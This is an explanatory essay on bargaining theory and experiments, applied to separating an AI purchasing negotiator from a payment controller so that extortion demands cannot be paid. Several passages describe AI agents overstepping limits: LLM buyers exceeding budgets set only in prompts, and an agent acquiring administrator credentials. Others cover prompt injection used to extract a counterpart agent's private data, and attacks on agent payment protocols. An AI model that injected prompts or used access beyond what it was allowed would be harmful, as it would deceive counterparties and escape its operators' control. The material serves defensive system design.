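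The kinds of delegation they had in mind resemble Schelling's two: incentives, which leave the decision to the agent, and instructions, which give her a complete plan to follow. A negotiator without access to money is in effect under instructions, but its permissions are easy to alter in private. A firm that wants to change an employee's pay needs her agreement, whereas an administrator can restore an AI agent's access to the bank account without asking it. (Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody can change the contract once the other side has begun to act.)

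Even a small chance that the threatener will see the split can make a real one worthwhile. Koçkesen and Ok note that their equilibrium with the tough agent survives the removal of inferior choices if there is any chance that the proposer sees the contract, because toughness then has some benefit to weigh against its drawbacks. In the extortion example, suppose that a real split costs the firm 5 to run and that threateners trust firms that announce one. A firm with a false split loses 100 if a threatener discovers the truth and nothing otherwise, so the real split is the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 5%. Former employees and leaked documents might easily make discovery that likely.

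The calculation changes if threateners are suspicious and leave a firm alone only after seeing that its split is real. A firm with a false split then always receives a threat and pays 100. A firm with a real split loses nothing to the threatener if he sees that it is real, and loses 400 if he doesn't. The real split is therefore worth having only if the chance that he sees it is above about 76%. At any chance between 5% and 76%, either attitude is self-fulfilling, because firms mostly build real splits when threateners are trusting and hardly ever do when threateners are suspicious. An early adopter is more likely to meet suspicious threateners.

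If a firm is threatened repeatedly, outsiders can judge it by how it behaved last time. In the simplified game, a single refusal would prove that the split was real. With the earlier chances of payment (0.15 with the split and 0.6 without it), each known refusal slightly more than doubles the odds that the firm has a split, provided the refusals are independent of one another. A threatener who starts at even odds would need to hear of three refusals before he put the probability of a split above 0.87. If each refusal ends in publication, the firm will have lost 1,200 by then. The record may also mislead the threatener. Gangs make refusals public by releasing the files, while both sides usually keep payments quiet, so a firm with three known refusals may also have paid several times. The payment to Kairos, for example, became known only through a leak.

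### Checks that can be wrong or cost something

So far the threatener has seen either the negotiator's true permissions or nothing. More often he would have imperfect evidence, such as a page on the firm's website or the negotiator's response to a trial request for a refund. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second player's observation can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

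Suppose that every firm with an announced split really has one, and that threateners know this. If a test indicates that a firm's negotiator can pay, the threatener assumes the test was wrong and stays away. But then a firm can save the 5 that the split costs without being threatened, so firms abandon their splits. The opposite situation, in which no firm has a real split, is stable. Threateners dismiss good results as errors and threaten everyone, and a firm that built a real split would lose 400 instead of 100.

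*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997), a reply to Bagwell, shows that his result depends on ruling out equilibria in which players choose at random. Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium, called "mixed", that comes close to the full benefit of commitment when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives the probabilities for a similar game. The first player makes the commitment 99% of the time if the second player's information is wrong 1% of the time, and 90% of the time if it is wrong 10% of the time.

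The extortion example has such an equilibrium too. If the test is wrong 10% of the time for honest and lying firms alike, then of 1,000 firms that announce a split, about 972 have a real one and 28 are lying. The test wrongly reports about 97 of the honest firms as able to pay and correctly reports about 25 of the liars as able to pay. A firm reported as able to pay therefore still has a 79% chance of having a real split, and at exactly that probability the threatener does equally well whether or not he goes ahead. He threatens one in ten of these firms and none of the others. Honest and lying firms then both lose 9 on average, so neither has a reason to switch, and both lose far less than the 100 that every firm would lose if threateners ignored the test.

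With an error rate of 1%, the loss falls to just over 5, nearly all of it the cost of running the split. The arrangement breaks down when the test is wrong about one time in five, because a false result costs an honest firm 400, while detection costs a liar only 100.

Both sides of this debate accept that both equilibria exist, but they disagree about which one people would play. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium, and the combination picked the mixed one. Experienced players in Huck and Müller's laboratory test also ended up close to it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reassuring half of the result to games with more players, showing that at least one outcome that is reasonable under perfect observation is still approximately available when the noise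 is small, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs. Uncertainty about whether one is facing an agent at all may matter even less. Ferreira (2010), in *Bagwell's paradox, forward induction and outside option games*, showed that a little noise leaves forward induction intact in games where the first player can opt out.

A threatener may also decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the first player's action costs the second player even a little, then in many standard games both get the same payoffs as if he could not observe it. The difficulty resembles Bagwell's, because a threatener who is sure of what he will find has no reason to pay to look, and once he stops looking, the firm has no reason to keep its split. The result requires fully rational players, however, and commitment regains its value when players make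 mistakes the way real people do. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that even with rational players, one mixed equilibrium preserves the whole value of commitment when the second player can buy more or less precise information about the first.

Extortionists already put effort into choosing victims, and a one-minute check would add little to the threat's cost of 5 in the example. But a gang that writes to thousands of firms would not spend even a minute on each, so a firm that hopes to deter such a gang needs a proof that takes almost no effort to check.

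## How people bargain with delegates and binding limits in experiments

Several games in the previous section have two equilibria, one in which a split deters threats and one in which threateners ignore it. Economists have had volunteers play similar games for money, and the results give some idea of how people respond to a delegate or a binding limit.

Most of these experiments use the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, usually neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share, but real responders often don't. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises evidence that proposers offer 40–50% on average and that responders usually reject offers of 20% or less.

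None of the experiments below involved extortion. A low offer stands in for a threat, as it did in Koçkesen and Ok's game, and the responder stands in for the firm. But the players, most of them students, are dividing a windfall, and at worst they go home with a few euros less. A firm facing extortion has nothing to gain, and the person threatening it may have to spend money or risk arrest to carry out the threat. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people notice limits than about how many threats a split would prevent.

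### Delegates with hidden instructions

Fershtman and Gneezy let players in an ultimatum game send delegates. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegating helped whichever side did it, proposer or responder. Schelling would have expected this for responders. When the incentives were hidden, responders did worse by delegating, because proposers expected the delegate to accept low offers.

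Proposers had some reason to expect delegates to accept low offers. A responder who bargains for himself may reject a low offer out of anger, and the proposer knows this. A delegate has less reason to feel insulted, and if her fee depends on a deal, rejecting the offer costs her money. When the responder sent a delegate, proposers no longer had to worry about his anger, and they could see nothing else that would make her refuse.

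An AI negotiator could have the same effect. A stranger might expect a finance officer, but not a program, to be outraged by an extortion demand and refuse it on principle. If he can't see that the program has no access to money, he may think the firm is an easier target than when a person answered the mail.

Proposers also did better with delegates, although a proposer in an ultimatum game has no need to commit himself. When delegation was optional, 73% of Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers chose it. Sutan and Vranceanu's *Lying about Delegation* suggests that delegates helped because responders could no longer blame the proposer for a poor offer, or didn't want to punish the delegate. An extortionist could try to get the same effect by saying that he only passes on messages and that a partner sets the price.

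Using agents may also make bargaining fail more often. Schotter and colleagues (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, observed that face-to-face bargaining works very well in the laboratory but often seems to break down outside it. They attributed the difference to real negotiators usually being agents. This risk, like the danger of rigid instructions, matters more when a firm is buying steel than when it faces extortion.

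### False claims of delegation

Sutan and Vranceanu studied how often people would lie about having delegated a decision. They recruited 255 participants at a business school in Dijon and put them in groups of three, each with a proposer, a responder and a possible delegate. Each group had 200 points to divide, worth €4. The responder received an offer of either 80 points or 30, and could not check who had chosen it.

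In the main version, a proposer could delegate the decision, admit to deciding himself and offer 80, or offer 30 and falsely say that the delegate had decided. Of the proposers, 20% delegated, 37% admitted to deciding themselves, and 43% falsely claimed to have delegated. About two-thirds of all claims to have delegated were therefore false. All the poor offers came with such a claim, but the proposer had made nearly four in five of them himself.

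If firms lied about their splits as often as these students lied about their delegates, a claimed split would have about a 32% chance of being real. In the simplified extortion game, a threatener stays away only if that chance is at least 79%, so he would ignore the claim.

The responders did not seem so suspicious. They accepted 72% of the poor offers. In another version, where lying was impossible and every poor offer really came from a delegate, they accepted 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (In a small comparison game without delegates, responders accepted 54% of offers of 30 points.) Either they believed the claims or they didn't much care who had decided. The experiment can't show which, because responders never saw a poor offer without the claim.

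Sutan and Vranceanu also tried a version in which the delegate could refuse to take the blame for a decision she had not made. Refusing cost her 10 points, and 19% of delegates did it. But more proposers now tried to lie (53%), so about as many lies as before reached the responders. Responders still accepted poor offers more often than before, between 83% and 87% of the time. Sutan and Vranceanu think this may be because responders expected somebody in the chain to have been honest. If so, the safeguard made responders too trusting, since about two-thirds of the poor offers still came from lying proposers.

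A firm would be rash to conclude that threateners will take its word too, because they have a much stronger reason to doubt it than the responders did. A responder who suspected a lie had to give up 30 points to act on his suspicion. A threatener who suspects that a firm is lying about its split can make his threat, and he gains 95 if he is right.

### Minimum demands that the other side can see

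Chlaß and Miettinen ran the cleanest test of whether it matters that the proposer can see the responder's minimum. They had 288 students in Jena divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a different partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In every version, the responder named the smallest amount he would accept. In the first version, the proposer could not see this minimum. In the second, the proposer saw it before making an offer, and the responder could not go back on it.

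If players were purely selfish, the proposer would keep nearly everything when the responder's minimum was hidden, but a responder with a visible minimum would insist on €10, leaving the proposer the €2 he would get anyway. In the experiment, visible minimums were an estimated €2.70 higher than hidden ones in the final round, and responders who used them earned about €2.30 more. But these responders asked for only about €6 on average, or half the money.

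Their gain came from fewer failed offers, not at the expense of proposers, who earned about as much in the final round as they did when the minimum was hidden. Proposers who could see the limit didn't waste offers below it. By the end, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely, and in the late rounds nearly every pair reached a deal. The equivalent in extortion would be a threatener who sees that the negotiator cannot pay and so doesn't make a threat that would end badly for both sides.

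A negotiator that cannot give anything up is like a responder who insists on the whole €10, since in both cases the other side gains nothing from the encounter. But none of the responders' 1,536 commitments was set at €10. The experiment therefore shows that people respect a visible demand for an equal share, and provides little evidence of how they would treat a limit that leaves them nothing.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that responders held back partly because a harsh commitment takes options away from the proposer, who may resent this and retaliate. A proposer who retaliated by rejecting a demand for €9 would have lost only €1. Still, when only responders could commit, about a fifth of them asked for €7 or more, and proposers only partly learned to give in.

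A threatener may be less likely to retaliate in this way against a firm whose negotiator cannot pay. He has a weaker grievance than the proposer, who could feel entitled to a share of money that an experimenter had provided for both players. In the running example, carrying out the threat would also cost him 20, which is a lot to lose out of spite. Threateners with a reputation to protect have other reasons to carry out threats, but this experiment doesn't test those reasons because no player met the same partner twice.

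In the third version, both players could commit themselves at the same time. Proposers did so even though they had no good reason to, since they could wait to see the responder's minimum and then match it. This might have led to the trap Schelling described, in which two people bind themselves by post to incompatible positions. But by the last rounds nearly everyone on both sides had settled on €5 or €6, and hardly any commitments clashed.

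The students avoided the trap because both sides had the same idea of a fair division. A firm facing extortion thinks the fair payment is nothing, while the extortionist wants as much as he can get, so the good results for simultaneous commitments probably don't carry over to extortion.

### Commitments that leave a way out

Chlaß and Miettinen made every commitment irrevocable. When people can choose how firmly to bind themselves, many keep the option of backing out. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, had responders announce a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. The proposer saw both before making an offer.

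If a responder announces a minimum of €6, with a €2 penalty for accepting less, he still gains by accepting €5. He keeps €3 after paying the penalty, and refusing would leave him with nothing. A proposer who works this out has no reason to respect the minimum. As with the bet in Schelling's house example, the penalty has to be large enough to make backing down pointless, which here means about as large as the minimum.

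Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty that large, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. Women and people who dislike unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a weaker penalty. Chen and colleagues found little evidence that responders chose weaker penalties to leave room for a deal in case the proposer had a firm limit. They told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and according to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information did not affect responders' commitments.

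This looks much like what happens at companies that have a policy against paying ransoms and then pay. Their policies set a limit, which is to pay nothing, but carry hardly any penalty for breaking it. The experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond ransomware, and that people who are free to design their own commitments often make them too weak, even when stronger ones are available and work better. A threatener who knows this has reason to ask how easily the firm could restore the negotiator's access to money.

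Even a large and visible penalty may change other people's behaviour only slightly. *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) describes one of the few experiments here that did not rely on students. Its participants, 2,041 adults in the United Kingdom, played buyers and sellers in a dispute over a defective phone. The seller knew whether the buyer's claim was worth 50 or 150 points, but the buyer did not. The seller offered a settlement, and if the buyer refused it, they went to trial, which cost them 30 points each.

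In some groups, the seller could add a pledge to his offer that, if the buyer refused, he would give a research fund the same amount he had to pay the buyer. A seller with a weak case would have to give 150 points and one with a strong case only 50, so the pledge signaled a strong case. Participants who played buyers faced a computer program that they knew made rational choices. It offered 20 points when its case was strong, and always added the pledge if it could.

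The pledge raised acceptance of these low offers from 13.9% to 19.4%. Fully rational buyers would have accepted about 38% without the pledge and 68% with it. Buyers therefore responded in the predicted direction, but by 5.5 percentage points instead of about 30. If threateners also underreact to commitments, a firm with a real and visible split would still receive many of the threats that the split deters in the models. Professional extortionists may well respond more rationally, because they have more practice and more at stake than someone earning £1.62 for a 13-minute study.

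When its case was weak, the program offered 120 points without a pledge. This was the most a buyer could keep after a trial, so refusing could never earn a buyer more. Buyers accepted 92% of these offers when the program could not make pledges, but only 86% when it could have made one and didn't. Guerra and colleagues call this "signaling by omission".

Firms without a split might suffer from the same inference. At present, hardly anyone would expect a firm to prove that its negotiator can't pay, so a threatener learns little when a firm doesn't. If such proofs became common, he could take a missing one as a sign that the negotiator can pay, and threats might shift towards firms that didn't offer them.

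### Choosing not to look

A threatener who can check a firm's split may be better off not checking, if the firm knows he won't. In the simplified extortion game, a firm that expects him to check will build a real split, and he gets nothing. If the firm knows he won't check, a split can't deter him, so the firm does better to keep the power to pay, and he gains 95.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand the advantage of committing not to learn an opponent's demand. They had 254 students in Copenhagen play a bargaining game for 15 rounds. Two players each demanded part of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands came to more than 100. The first player made his demand before the second. If the second player saw a demand for 65, he could take the remaining 35 or leave both with nothing. He might therefore prefer to announce beforehand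 that he would not look, so that the first player could not use a high demand to make him settle for less.

In one version, the first player learned, before making his demand, whether the second would look at it. At the start, fewer than 40% of second players chose not to look, but the share rose to more than 85% by the end. Second players earned more by not looking. When the first player knew the second would look, he demanded about 63 points on average, and the second earned 31. When he knew the second would not look, both usually demanded 50, and the second earned 46.

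In another version, the second player made the same choice in secret. Only 18% chose not to look. The first players demanded about 60 points whatever the second had chosen, so second players who hadn't looked and asked for half usually got no deal. Those who didn't look earned 21 points on average, compared with 34 for those who did. Binding oneself helped when the other side could see it but lowered earnings when it was hidden. A firm that hides its negotiator's inability to pay is in much the same position as the players who secretly did not look.

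Players needed several rounds to learn the value of not looking, whereas most of those whose choice was secret correctly looked from the start. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier paper on the same experiment, suggested that people arrive believing that information is generally good and have to unlearn this. A gang that attacks hundreds of firms has many chances to learn, but a firm that receives one serious threat in many years may never discover from its own experience that giving up an option can help.

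Staying ignorant is harder for an extortionist than it was for the students. Poulsen deliberately gave players no chance to revise a commitment, and the laboratory's software prevented anyone who had chosen not to look from changing his mind. An extortionist who says he never reads about his victims' payment systems can start reading at any time. His claim is most believable if he sends the same demand to thousands of firms, because everyone can see that investigating each one would cost too much.

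If firms have built splits for other reasons, such as preventing fraud, a threatener also no longer gains by refusing to check whether they can pay. His refusal can't discourage them from building splits, and he loses 25 every time he threatens a firm that cannot pay.

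## Building the split into AI agents and proving it to others

Whether a split stops the stranger's $50,000 demand depends on how the firm builds the split. Suppose the negotiator is a language model that reads the purchasing inbox. It can reply to messages and send payment requests to the controller. Each request is a form with fields for a supplier number, an order number, an amount and a due date, and no space for comments.

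The controller in this example is an ordinary program that follows a few fixed rules. It looks for the supplier on the firm's approved list, finds the order, checks the warehouse's records to see whether the goods arrived, and makes sure nobody has already paid for them. If everything matches, it pays into the bank account the firm has on file for that supplier, even if the sender has given the negotiator a different one.

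The stranger is not a supplier and has no order, so the negotiator cannot fill in the form and can only reply that it has no way to pay. If he disguises his demand as an overdue invoice for consulting, he may fool the negotiator into submitting a request with an order number he made up. The controller finds no such order and refuses. It would also refuse if the negotiator had understood the threat and tried to pay.

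This protection fails if the negotiator can create the records that the controller checks. A negotiator that could add a supplier, issue an order and confirm delivery could get the controller to pay anyone. In this firm, staff approve new suppliers, the controller issues the orders and the warehouse records deliveries. The warehouse can't record services such as consulting, so a member of staff has to confirm that the supplier did the work.

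| | Negotiator | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| May read | Messages from outsiders, product needs, rough market prices | Request forms, orders, delivery records, bank details on file |
| May do | Reply, haggle, recommend deals, submit request forms | Issue orders, release payments |
| Must not have | Payment credentials, power to bind the firm, passwords, names of people who approve payments, control over its own permissions | Messages from outsiders, or the negotiator's account of them |

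A negotiator that doesn't know the highest price the firm would pay may agree to too much, but a language model that knows it may reveal it, as most of the 17 models in *Faithful Delegates?* did. Other negotiators will try to get it. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes an MIT tournament with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection to try to extract its counterparts' private information. The firm can give the price limit only to the controller, which accepts or rejects each proposed deal. A seller could still find the limit by getting the negotiator to propose one price after another, so the controller should allow only a few proposals per order.

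A negotiator that starts without the power to pay may also acquire it. It might open an account with a supplier that gives new customers credit, or sign up for a free service that comes with access to the firm's other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a server that can only read data. The price is within budget and the order is correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credentials.

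Zhu and Wang propose a broker, a separate program that holds whatever the agent acquires until the broker has established what the new item can do. The agent never receives the credentials, and the broker authorises each use of them. In a test on event sequences they had prepared, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The design assumes that everything the agent acquires passes through the broker, which is hard to guarantee for a program with a web browser and an email address.

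### Limits in a prompt and limits in the software

A firm could avoid most of this work by giving one agent the money and telling it not to pay extortion, but the agent would still be able to pay. The firm would therefore depend on it to read the instruction correctly and obey it under pressure. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's more general remark that people are able to use delegated power for more purposes than they are permitted to.

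Language models sometimes break a limit they were told to keep, even without much pressure. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's prompt stated a budget and told the model to reject any deal above it, but the software did not enforce the limit. Buyers exceeded the budget in between 0.36% of cases (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model). OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator of the nine, did so in 2.73%. All the breaches happened when a limit matters most, with the budget below the retail price.

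At a failure rate of 2.73%, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of getting through within 25 attempts if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts on one model are probably not independent, and many may fail for the same reason. But the sellers in this experiment were only haggling, while an extortionist can change his wording until something works.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit on 765 tasks, using tools that charged a fee for each use. When the prompt stated the budget and the amount spent so far but nothing enforced the limit, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. When software blocked any purchase that would break the budget, neither model ever overspent. The blocked agents also solved more tasks. GPT-4.1 mini solved 31% with the prompt alone and between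 45% and 64% with five different methods of enforcement, although some of these methods also helped it plan its spending.

All these models are well behind the best ones now available, but better models alone may not solve the problem. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well five leading agents could predict how much more of their budget they would use and warn when they were unlikely to finish within it. This ability correlated only loosely with the agents' general strength, at about 0.35. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents frequently exceed a computing budget stated in the prompt unless their training penalised going over budget. Agents trained with this penalty kept to budgets much better, including budgets they had not encountered before.

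Training may therefore make an undivided agent harder to extort. But these experiments measured careless overspending, and an agent that has learned to watch its costs may still decide to pay $50,000 to avoid losing $200,000. A negotiator without payment credentials cannot make that payment, even if it decides to.

### What a signed mandate guarantees

Payment companies already separate shopping from paying, mainly to prevent fraud and mistakes. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Under AP2, a shopping agent chooses goods and fills a basket, while a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the payment details. PayPal, a participant, says that only credential providers handle card data and authentication.

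The credential provider releases a payment token only after checking a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. The mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the basket that the merchant has signed. If anyone changes the price afterwards or attaches the mandate to another basket, the fingerprints no longer match and the payment fails.

How closely this resembles the split depends on whether the user is present. A user who is present approves the basket on a trusted screen, and the agent can't complete the purchase without that approval. A user who wants to leave signs limits in advance, such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted merchants, and the agent then signs each purchase with its own key. This agent can pay, so a merchant on the list could still profit by threatening it. The list would keep out the stranger, who is not a supplier, unless he can sell through a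 permitted merchant. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes marketplaces that pass orders on to sellers the user never sees, so a list that names the marketplace does not determine who gets the money.

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to the protocol's second version, which came out in April 2026, and rated eight high risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that a valid signature does not show that a purchase is what the user wanted. The signature protects the mandate after it is signed, but a dishonest merchant can mislead the agent earlier, while it reads product descriptions and messages and chooses what to put in the basket.

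In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in the rules themselves. They described AP2 and three other protocols mathematically and used a program to search for sequences of steps leading to a forbidden result. They assumed that the agent might take any action the rules allowed, and they trusted the wallet only for the terms it had explicitly authenticated. Across 86 test cases, they found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. They also found that a transaction could differ from what the user had authorised even when every step was valid on its own.

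A signature may also allow more than it appears to. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who approves a payment of up to $25 in digital dollars to a coffee merchant by Friday. The wallet signs a permit that shows the right merchant, amount and date. But for this type of permit, Friday is only the deadline for submitting it. Once it is submitted, whoever controls the merchant's key can move the $25 to anyone, at any time.

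You et al. generated 2,130 signed objects of various types. Of these, 1,680 allowed some transfer that the buyer had not approved, and 265 of those passed both a check of the displayed details and a check against a list of approved addresses. You et al. wrote a program that can work out every transfer a signature would allow before the wallet signs anything. It rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. A controller that signs payments needs this kind of check, because comparing the request form with the order would not reveal the extra transfers a signature would allow.

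A threatener who hears that a firm uses AP2 learns little about whether the firm has a split. The AP2 specification allows one organisation to fill several of the protocol's five roles, so a firm could run the shopping agent and the wallet as a single system. Few firms may be using AP2 yet. Early in 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues described it in *SoK* as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. Other protocols were further along. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, was running on a live network, and Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days for another, x402.

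### When the negotiator passes the threat on

A negotiator with no access to money can still get the stranger paid by telling the finance officer about the stranger's email. In the earlier model, the threatener expected to lose 7 when 30% of threats reached the controller, but he would expect to gain 35 if the negotiator forwarded all of them.

If the negotiator forwards the thief's email to the finance officer, the threat reaches someone who can pay. Summarising the email is hardly better. The negotiator might also recommend paying, which would make the finance officer more likely to give in. Making the negotiator more loyal to the firm wouldn't help, because once the thief has the files, a loyal adviser has good reason to recommend paying.

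Agency law would normally require a negotiator to report a threat. Kolt cites the rule in the Restatement, an influential American summary of that law, that an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal would wish to have. A threat to publish the firm's files is surely one of them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, observe that a firm can require software to report such facts and, unlike with a human agent, leave it little room to disobey. They present this as a strength of software, and for most purposes it is, but the split loses most of its benefit if the negotiator reliably reports every threat to the person with the money.

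The firm can't have the negotiator delete threats either, because the firm needs to know about the theft to close the security hole, warn the people whose data the thief took and call the police. The negotiator could instead report threats to a security team that has no power to pay. Someone on that team may still tell the finance officer, or be obliged to tell the directors, so some threats will get through. But they will arrive later, and from someone whose job is to deal with the theft rather than to get the stranger an answer.

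Inside the software, the request form should give the negotiator no way to argue with the controller. A comments box would let it argue, which would be a particular problem if the controller were also a language model, because the stranger could write text for the negotiator to copy into the box. Aviv and colleagues' analysis of AP2 assumes that the screen on which the user approves a purchase does not run on a language model. A firm has good reason to make the same choice for its controller, because the wording of an email cannot sway a program that only compares order numbers, although false records can still lead to a wrong decision.

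The two components may influence each other in less obvious ways if they share documents, memory or tools. Aviv and colleagues studied a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent that used the same tool server, the program through which an agent looks up prices or carries out actions. Whoever controlled that server could interfere with both agents. The same would apply to a negotiator and a controller that shared a server. Mao and colleagues describe 12 routes by which a failure in one part of an AI payment system can cause harm in another, for example when someone deceives the agent and the wallet then sends the money. They mark some as speculative because they found little direct evidence of them.

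The negotiator's job is to recommend deals, so it also has a legitimate way to communicate with the rest of the firm. If the stranger persuades it to recommend him as a new consultant, the staff who approve suppliers will see an ordinary proposal with no threat in it. They need to check new suppliers themselves rather than rely on the negotiator's description.

### Promises that may bind the firm anyway

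A negotiator without payment credentials can still write "We accept your $50,000 consulting contract." Whether that sentence binds the firm depends on the law of agency, which distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, including what the agent can reasonably infer from it. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service.

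An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised to act. A firm that lets a program handle all its supplier correspondence under the name "purchasing agent", and has honoured every deal it made, gives suppliers good reason to think that the program can accept a contract. Software permissions that a supplier cannot see make no difference. Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects such outsiders because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the others.

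Software cannot consent to act for someone, so it does not fit the legal definition of an agent, but a firm may still be responsible for what its software tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect account of the airline's discount rules. The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, not as a question of authority. Desai and Riedl mention this case and another in which a company's software quoted customers the wrong prices and its chief executive chose to honour them.

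The stranger would gain little from such a promise, because courts generally release people from contracts they made under an improper threat, and he would have to identify himself to sue. The firm has more to fear from a real supplier who mixes a threat with ordinary business and later denies having made it, since that supplier has a contract, a plausible reason for it and a lawyer.

A clear notice would remove most of this risk. The firm could state on its website and in every message that the negotiator cannot accept contracts and that only an order from the controller binds the firm. A supplier who has read this can't reasonably believe otherwise, unless the firm regularly honours the negotiator's informal promises. Desai and Riedl think software can enforce such limits better than the law can with human agents, because it can require outsiders to know how far an agent's authority extends.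 For example, a supplier's ordering system could reject any order without the controller's digital signature.

### How good a proof has to be

In the model, the threatener stayed away only if he was at least about 87% sure that the split was real. Suppose that half of the firms announcing a split have one, and that a real split always passes his check. The check then has to expose about 85% of the false announcements to make him that sure. In Sutan and Vranceanu's experiment, students told the truth about delegating 32% of the time. If firms' announcements were true at that rate, the check would have to expose about 93% of the false ones.

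Publishing a negotiator's code exposes almost none of the ways it could still pay. A firm can publish a negotiator that has no payment functions and run a different one. For any honest program, somebody can write another that displays the honest program's code on request, behaves identically in every test and pays when it receives a real threat. Inspecting the negotiator's code is also often insufficient because its power to pay may depend on settings at the firm's bank or cloud provider.

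Hardware attestation lets an outsider check whether a computer is running the published code. A special chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. The outsider compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. If the program also signs its emails with a key that never leaves the protected part of the computer, the outsider can tell that they came from that program and not from another one using the same inbox.

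A determined firm might still cheat, because it owns the computer. Researchers with physical access to such machines have more than once extracted the secret keys, and anyone who has a key can sign a false fingerprint. Few firms would go to that trouble to mislead a thief. A bigger weakness is that the fingerprint identifies the program but not what the program can access. A negotiator with a web browser but no payment code could still log in to the firm's bank if someone sent it the password.

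Zhu and Wang point out that whether a program could ever acquire a given permission is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every system. It can be answered for a simple enough system. A negotiator that can only send emails and submit a four-field form is much easier to check than one that can browse the web, install tools and open accounts, so a firm that wants to prove its split may have to accept a less capable negotiator.

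It may be easier to prove how the money is controlled than how the negotiator works. If a bank acts only on instructions signed with keys that the negotiator does not have, the negotiator's code hardly matters. The bank could confirm this in a signed statement, and it has less reason than the firm to lie. For digital currency on a public blockchain, anyone can read the rules for moving the funds without asking the firm or a bank. But signed permits of the kind that You and colleagues studied leave no trace on the blockchain until somebody submits them, so the negotiator might be holding one that the blockchain does not show. Either kind of evidence also covers only the accounts that the firm chooses to show.

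The firm could also sign a statement itself. Some AI agents already publish an "AgentCard", a document that lists the agent's identity, address and capabilities, and a firm could use one to declare that its negotiator cannot pay. The signature proves who made the declaration but not that it is true. Mandates don't solve this problem, because they are meant to show merchants that an agent may buy something, and an agent that shows no mandate may still have one. The firm loses nothing by lying to an extortionist, so its declaration would be more credible if it also made it to its insurer as a condition of cover, because it could then lose the policy if the declaration were false.

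An outside auditor can inspect bank settings and permissions that the firm would never publish, so an audit should expose far more false splits than published code does. But the firm pays the auditor, and it can restore the negotiator's access the day after the inspection. Unannounced repeat visits would make restoring access riskier. The published audit report should leave out who can approve payments.

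A threatener who trusts none of this can run his own tests, for instance by asking the negotiator for small refunds. But even if the tests were independent and resembled the real threat, a hundred refusals in a row would still be consistent with a negotiator that pays about 3% of the time. A record of past refusals is also incomplete, since payments usually stay secret.

### The people behind the negotiator

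A statement from a bank, a recent audit and an attested program might well convince a careful threatener that a firm's negotiator cannot pay, because someone with the right access can check one program's permissions on a particular day. To convince him that nobody at the firm will pay, the firm would have to prove what several people will decide, and some of them may not know that themselves.

These people also have more ways to pay than the negotiator had. The controller in the example refuses the stranger because he has no order, but somebody at the firm wrote the controller's rules and can change them. The directors could use another account, borrow the money or ask the insurer to pay on the firm's behalf. The firm can't remove all these options and stay in business. It can make payment slower or require more people to agree, and a threatener might be able to check those rules, but people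 would still decide whether to pay.

A threatener with a 60% chance of reaching the controller will make the threat even if he is certain of the split, unless he thinks the chance of the controller giving in is below about 35%. Evidence about the negotiator's permissions gives him no reason to lower that estimate, but it does give him a reason to send his next message to someone other than the negotiator.

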